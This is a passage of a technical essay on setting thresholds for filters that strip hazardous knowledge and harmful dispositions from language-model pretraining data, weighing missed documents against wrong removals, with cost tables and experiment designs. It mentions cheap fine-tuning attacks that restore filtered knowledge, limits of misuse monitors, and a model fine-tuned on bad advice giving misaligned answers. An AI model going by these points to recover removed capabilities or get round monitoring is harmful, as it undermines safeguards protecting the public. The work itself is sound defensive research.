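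A review of how viruses adapt to new hosts is unlikely to affect a model's dispositions, so only the first term matters. Reviews gather findings from many papers, so a filter that misses one review could undo dozens of correct removals. This also makes reviews valuable to vaccine researchers. *M*₁ and *V* are both high, and the probability at which removal becomes worthwhile, *V*/*M*₁, may be about the same as for an ordinary paper. The decision then depends largely on who will use the model.

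### Who will use the model

The table shows how the threshold for hazardous knowledge might change with the type of release. The harm values are invented, and one ordinary wrong removal from an open-weight model's pretraining data counts as 1.

| Release | Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrong removal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Closed access with monitoring | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
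| Open weights, plus a fuller version for vetted users | 200 | 0.4 | 0.2% |

A missed document does the most harm in an open-weight model, because users can remove any monitoring and the developer can't recall the copies. But filtering protects only against people who can't restore the knowledge themselves. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance on viral proteins for at most about $80 of computing time, using the sequences they had removed. They estimated that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning attacks cost about $50 in computing time. A very low threshold is therefore easiest to justify when the removed material is hard to find or assemble. When the material is in a public database, filtering still stops casual users but not a skilled attacker.

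Specialists can also make up for wrong removals by fine-tuning an open-weight model on their own harmless documents. A hospital might do this, but a student with one question won't. Fine-tuning can also have side effects. In Maiwald's 650-million-parameter models, restoring performance on viral proteins slightly raised the loss on other proteins, but by more than the original filtering had changed it.

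The threshold for dispositions should depend less on the type of release than the threshold for hazardous knowledge does. Anyone with the weights can train a model to comply with harmful requests, whether or not its developer filtered the corpus. The main reason to filter for dispositions is to improve how the model treats ordinary users, which matters in both open and closed models. Open release does add some risk, because other developers may weaken the safety training that was correcting the effects of missed documents.

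For closed-access models, the table's cost of 20 assumes that monitoring stops 95% of misuse and that there is a 5% chance of someone stealing the weights. The expected harm from a miss is then about a tenth of what it would be with open weights. Filtering still has value under these assumptions. O'Brien and colleagues note that monitors are unlikely to stop every attack, and that a model's resistance to fine-tuning is stronger evidence that it really lacks a dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge has to reason at greater length about a hazardous task, which gives a monitor more text for detecting it.

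If a developer gives vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, a separate model trained on fuller data, those users lose little when the filter removes a virology paper from the public model's training data. The developer can then choose a lower threshold for the public model. Wrong removals still hurt people without access to the fuller model, such as a nurse or a student.

Training a separate model for each group is expensive. Roland and colleagues instead use a form of gradient routing with a separate small module for each sensitive subject. Text labelled as virology always updates the virology module and updates the shared part of the model about half the time. The developer switches the module on for vetted users and off for everyone else, or deletes it before releasing the weights. In their experiment, one training run gave results close to those of five separately filtered models.

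This also changes the effect of labelling errors. When half the labels were missing, the model with its modules switched off performed as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model given 60% of the training, compared with 85% for ordinary filtering. As in the earlier gradient-routing experiments, the modules had apparently absorbed much of the knowledge in the unlabelled documents. A harmless paper wrongly labelled as virology is still useful to vetted users, and the shared part presumably learns something from it too. Roland's team hasn't tested whether the separation survives post-training, and they warn that there may be no way to cleanly separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

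*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes releasing a public and a private version of a model in one set of open weights. A secret key rearranges about 5% of the parameters, which turns the public version into the private one. In a model with 180 million parameters, the private version recalled all 400 invented biographies it had trained on, and the public version recalled none.

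The key doesn't remove hazardous knowledge that the public version learned from missed documents, so the filter for the shared corpus still needs high recall. The private knowledge is also present in every downloaded copy, and if an authorised user leaked the whole key, the developer couldn't withdraw it. This design therefore suits licensed or moderately sensitive material better than knowledge that could help someone cause mass casualties.

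## How can the cost of each error be measured and a threshold set?

The costs behind these thresholds, such as 200 for a miss in an open-weight model, are invented, but measurement can replace part of the guesswork. The simplest method is to filter one corpus at several thresholds, train a model on each version and compare the results.

### Anthropic's threshold sweep

Chen and colleagues did this for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text. Each pair used the same number of documents, so the filtered model wasn't at a disadvantage from training on less. They repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds and with three filters.

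The team gave the models multiple-choice questions related to weapons, along with harmless tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge, prose and code. At their chosen threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the models' lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. None of the harmless tests showed a significant drop, although the mathematics results moved up and down with the threshold.

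The reduction of a third is imprecise. Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points, and if that is one standard error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The team also seems to have chosen the threshold using the same test results it reports, and the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is. The unfiltered model scored only a little above guessing, so the experiment can't show how the filter would affect a model that would otherwise score well on the subject.

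The sweep shows that classifier scores can't replace retraining, because adding a higher-scoring classifier made the filter worse. Adding a list of dangerous names didn't consistently help either. The classifier test didn't predict these results, even though its harmful documents were a model's answers to questions from the same benchmark that the team later used on the trained models.

A sweep can identify the best of the tested thresholds for one model and one corpus. But moving the threshold changes both error rates at once, so the results don't show how much of the remaining 5.8 points came from missed documents, or whether a more accurate classifier would be worth using. To find out, a developer has to vary each error rate separately.

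### A procedure in six steps

1. Decide what counts as harmful, what happens to a flagged document and what replaces it.
2. Label samples of documents above and below each candidate threshold, and estimate how many errors of each kind it makes.
3. Return known numbers of missed harmful documents to a cleaned corpus, train small models on it and measure the harm.
4. Delete known numbers of harmless documents that match the filter's wrong removals, train more small models and measure the loss.
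5. Fit a curve to each set of results and extrapolate both curves to the full model.
6. Choose the threshold with the lowest total cost, then train a larger model with it and test that model on questions that played no part in the choice.

Suppose the developer is choosing between three settings for the example corpus of 410 million documents, of which 0.1% are harmful. Setting B is the filter from the earlier calculations.

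| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Missed documents | 41,000 | 8,200 | 2,050 |
| Wrongly removed documents | 410,000 | 4.1 million | 20.5 million |

Estimating the misses in step 2 takes more labels as the filter gets stricter. To get within 20%, the developer needs about a million labels for A, 4.7 million for B and 18 million for C.

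Comparing two settings takes far fewer labels, because only the documents on which they disagree matter. B removes about 3.7 million documents that A keeps, and one in 113 of them is harmful. Measuring that share to within 20% would take about 11,000 labels, or roughly five weeks' work for one person at a minute per label. Comparing C with B takes about 256,000 labels, because only one in 2,665 of the documents on which they disagree is harmful. Labelling errors are again a problem here, since marking one harmless document in a thousand as harmful would nearly quadruple the number counted as harmful.

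This shortcut is enough if every miss does the same harm. If harm levels off or jumps as misses accumulate, the developer also needs the total number of misses.

### From test scores to costs

Step 3 is the experiment proposed earlier for missed documents without a trigger, with doses from zero to 100,000. The returned documents should be ones that the filter missed. Documents it caught are easier to collect, but they are probably more explicit, so using them could make misses look worse than they are.

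Small doses may not produce a measurable effect. With a margin like Chen's, two models have to differ by about 1.1 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The developer can use larger doses, but then has to estimate the harm of a small dose from a curve fitted to the larger ones. The developer can also measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer. *DETER* used this kind of measure because small models' accuracy can stay close to that of random guessing while their probabilities change.

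In step 4, the deleted documents should match the real wrong removals in subject, length and source. For a biology filter, most of them would be harmless biology documents. The developer should fill the gap with the same kind of replacement text as in the real corpus, and test the model on the fields nearest the filter's target. Deleting an equal number of random harmless documents from another copy of the corpus would show how much of the loss comes from the subject and how much from having less original text.

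Calculating a cost ratio requires the results of both experiments and a judgment about how much each test matters. Suppose returning 1,000 documents raises the hazardous-knowledge score by 0.1 points, and deleting a million documents lowers a microbiology score by 0.2 points. If a point on one test matters as much as a point on the other, a miss does as much harm as 500 wrong removals. If a point of hazardous knowledge is ten times as important, the ratio is 5,000. No experiment can settle that weighting, so the developer should write it down before seeing which threshold it produces.

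### Extrapolating from small models

Testing only small models can make wrongly removing documents look beneficial even when it makes larger models worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared an unfiltered sample of the web with five versions that quality filters had cut to between 2% and 50% of its size. Models with 15 million parameters did better when trained on four of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version.

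The reversal probably matters less for a harm filter that removes 1% of a large corpus. The sample had only 670 million tokens, so training the larger models meant repeating it many times. A small field such as virology is closer to that shortage of new text.

Training settings can also reverse a comparison between datasets. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web corpus, and a slight increase in the learning rate changed which version performed better. When they used a much lower learning rate than usual, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets closely matched that of a carefully tuned billion-parameter model. A low learning rate should therefore help with step 4, but it is less suited to step 3 because the model may learn too little from a few hundred rare documents to show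 any harm. It also preserves only the order of the datasets, while a cost estimate needs the size of the differences between them.

For misses, the most detailed evidence on scale comes from Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They withheld the training signal for a chosen share of the examples of a skill, such as replying to check in chess. They then compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. Let *f* be the share of the skill's examples that the model still trained on. Compared with a model that trained on all of them, its odds of a correct reply are multiplied by

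(*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*),

where *τ* is what the rest of the corpus teaches about the skill, measured in units of what the skill's own examples add. The change in log-odds is the logarithm of this ratio. Harm therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the misses, down to a floor that no filter can lower.

In chess, *τ* fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as models improved. The table applies the formula to the three settings, taking *f* to be the share of harmful documents the filter misses.

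| Setting | Harmful text left in | Odds in a weaker model | Odds in a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 22% | 11% |
| B | 2% | 15% | 3.4% |
| C | 0.5% | 13% | 2.0% |
| No misses | 0% | 13% | 1.5% |

The odds are percentages of an unfiltered model's odds at the same stage. Moving from B to C cuts the odds by more than 40% in the stronger model but barely changes them in the weaker one. If hazardous knowledge follows this pattern, an experiment on weak models will underestimate the value of high recall.

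In these experiments, results from models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters predicted, with small errors, how much later models with 7 billion parameters would learn six skills when some of each skill's examples were withheld. But each prediction started from the large model's own results with the skill's examples left in. A developer who hasn't trained an unfiltered version of the full-size model would have to forecast those results too. The formula also fitted some skills poorly unless Marosi and Antal adjusted it to the data. None of the skills resembles weapons research.

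The results on resistance to retraining are less encouraging. Better models needed a smaller share of the withheld data to acquire the skill. Misses made retraining easier still. Chess models trained with 3% of the examples left in needed only a quarter as much retraining as models trained with none. A developer who measures resistance in a small model may therefore overestimate it in the full one.

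Isolated facts may not follow such a smooth curve. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, but recalled more as the share rose above 30%. At 20%, it had learned almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Larger models needed a smaller share. The team argues that training allocates a model's limited capacity to whatever reduces prediction errors most, so rare facts get none until the model is large enough.

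A small model could therefore show no harm from a dose that a larger model would learn from. A model can learn a good deal about escaping check from the rest of a chess corpus, but it can learn an invented person's birthday only from that person's biography. The exact details of a dangerous procedure are probably more like the birthday. However, the biographies' share of the text was thousands of times larger than the misses' share in the example, so the points where these jumps occurred don't carry over to it.

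Effects on dispositions can grow with scale as well, as the benefit of early moral comments did in Minder and colleagues' experiments.

A developer should train models of at least three sizes and check that the smallest learns the subject when nothing is removed. It also helps to fit the curve without the largest model and check whether it predicts that model's result. Since small models train on less text, the developer should run one series with the same number of missed documents as in the full corpus and another with the same share.

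### Influence estimates as a cheaper substitute

All this retraining is expensive. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how much a model's behaviour would change if one training document had slightly more weight. For a document *z*, the estimate is

−∇*φ* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*ℓ*(*z*).

Here *φ* measures the behaviour, *ℓ*(*z*) is the model's error in predicting the document, and ∇ is the direction of parameter change that increases *φ* or *ℓ* most quickly. *H* describes how the training error curves around the current parameters. Roughly, a document has a large influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that changes the behaviour.

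Influence scores are attractive because they estimate what a document does to the model, whereas harm scores are based on what the document is about. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested the difference by retraining in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to 45% of a broader set of questions. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered that rate to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing either a random fifth or the fifth rated worst by WildGuard, a harm classifier, barely changed the rate.

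The team then mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for influence, yet filtering by influence worked at least as well. So a nearly perfect harm scorer can be a poor guide to which documents do the most damage. The documents returned in step 3 should therefore be a random sample of the misses, since a few unusual ones could distort the estimated cost.

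These were a few thousand fine-tuning examples, and scores computed with one model worked less well on another. Pretraining is harder. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model to its pretraining documents. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson's team penalised about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

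Matlin and colleagues also point out that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing it are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't apply to the others. A threshold removes a group of documents, and the effect of removing a group isn't the sum of the scores of its single documents. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), simple word matching does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

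The saving may also disappear at full scale. *Influcoder* (2026) describes influence methods as too computationally demanding for modern training sets, and proposes training a small model to imitate their rankings. For now, influence estimates look most useful for deciding which kinds of missed documents to test first. Measuring the cost of missing those documents still requires retraining.

### Choosing between the three settings

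If every miss does the same harm, B is better than A once a miss is worse than about 112 wrong removals, and C is better than B above about 2,660. Each figure is the number of harmless documents per harmful one among the documents the two options treat differently, so the developer can calculate both directly from the labels in step 2. Someone who is confident that a miss is as bad as between 200 and 2,000 wrong removals can choose B without a more exact figure.

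The other harm curves lead to different answers. In the next table, letting through all 410,000 harmful documents costs the same on every curve, an average of 100 wrong removals per document. The logarithmic curve is the saturating one used earlier, with *k* = 100. Costs are in millions of wrong removals.

| Harm curve | No filter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 41.0 | **4.5** | 4.9 | 20.7 |
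| Logarithmic | 41.0 | 30.1 | **25.9** | 35.6 |
| Step at 250 misses | **41.0** | 41.4 | 45.1 | 61.5 |

On the logarithmic curve, setting B becomes better than setting A at an average cost of about 47 per harmful document, and C becomes better than B at about 246. The stricter settings become worthwhile at much lower costs because the last few thousand missed documents cause a large part of the harm.

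With a step at 250 misses, A is the best of the three settings however heavily the developer weights a miss, because none of them gets below 250 and A removes the fewest harmless documents. Using no filter is slightly better still. But a step at 5,000 misses would make C the only setting that prevents the harm, and a step at 20,000 would favour B. If the developer doesn't know where the step is, the logarithmic curve is again the better guide.

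The error counts are also uncertain. The next table shows how the two switching points move on the proportional curve if one estimate is wrong.

| Changed estimate | B beats A above | C beats B above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 2,660 |
| B's recall is 95%, not 98% | 180 | 890 |
| B's false-positive rate is 2%, not 1% | 237 | 2,000 |
| Base rate is 0.01%, not 0.1% | 1,125 | 26,700 |

If one miss is as bad as 500 wrong removals, B is still the best choice in every row except the last, where A is better. The developer should therefore put more effort into estimating the base rate than into refining B's recall.

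The calculation also weights every wrong removal equally, which is doubtful for C. In the earlier example, a quarter of the wrong removals came from microbiology, and B removed half of the harmless documents in that field. If microbiology made up the same share of wrong removals for A and C, A would remove about 5% of those documents and C would remove all of them. Losing a field's last good explanations does more damage than losing spare copies, so the real switching point between B and C is probably higher than 2,660.

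If one miss does as much harm as several hundred wrong removals, B is a sensible setting to take to the final test. If the larger model's scores fall outside the predicted range, the developer should refit the curves before training the full model. A new web crawl also needs new labels, since its base rate may differ.

### When a flagged document isn't deleted

Everything so far assumes that flagged documents are deleted. Suppose another action prevents a share *e* of the harm from a harmful document and costs *c* when the developer applies it to a harmless one. With *h* as the harm of a miss, the threshold becomes

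*c* / (*c* + *e* × *h*).

If *h* is 100, deletion with *c* = 1 and *e* = 1 has a threshold of about 1%. An action with *c* = 0.01 that prevents only half the harm (*e* = 0.5) has a threshold of about 0.02%, so the developer can flag many more documents.

Minder and colleagues added moral comments to documents and kept the originals. They knew from their audit that the classifier raised many false alarms, but still chose a threshold that favoured coverage. A false alarm only put a comment on a harmless page, while a miss left a harmful page without one. Each comment took less than a second on one graphics processor, and together the comments added about 0.55% to the training text. The team also deliberately commented on an equal amount of harmless text, so that the commenting voice wouldn't appear only beside harmful material.

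Comments would do little for hazardous knowledge, because the model still trains on the dangerous instructions. In the formula, *e* is then close to zero, so flagging is hardly ever worthwhile. Masking suits hazardous knowledge better, because with Rathi and Radford's loss masking, a false alarm removes the training signal from a few words instead of a whole page. Masking doesn't necessarily protect less than deletion, either. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, removing whole games that contained a check delayed the skill 78–87% as much as masking only the replies to check, when both methods left the same share of examples.

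Harsher actions need higher thresholds. *DETER* removed 20% of the corpus but trained its models against only the most medical 5%.

The more compute-intensive second scorer suggested earlier for restoring documents can also check flagged documents before the developer deletes them. Suppose setting C only flags documents, and the second scorer has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 2% on the flagged documents. Together they miss about 6,100 harmful documents, fewer than setting B, and wrongly remove about 410,000 harmless ones, the same as setting A.

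If the second scorer repeats more of the first one's mistakes and wrongly removes 20% of the harmless documents instead of 2%, the pair does little better than B alone. A second scorer can also return harmful documents to the corpus, which may be what happened when Chen and colleagues added their second classifier. Removing the highest-scoring documents outright and sending only the borderline ones to the second scorer would limit that risk.
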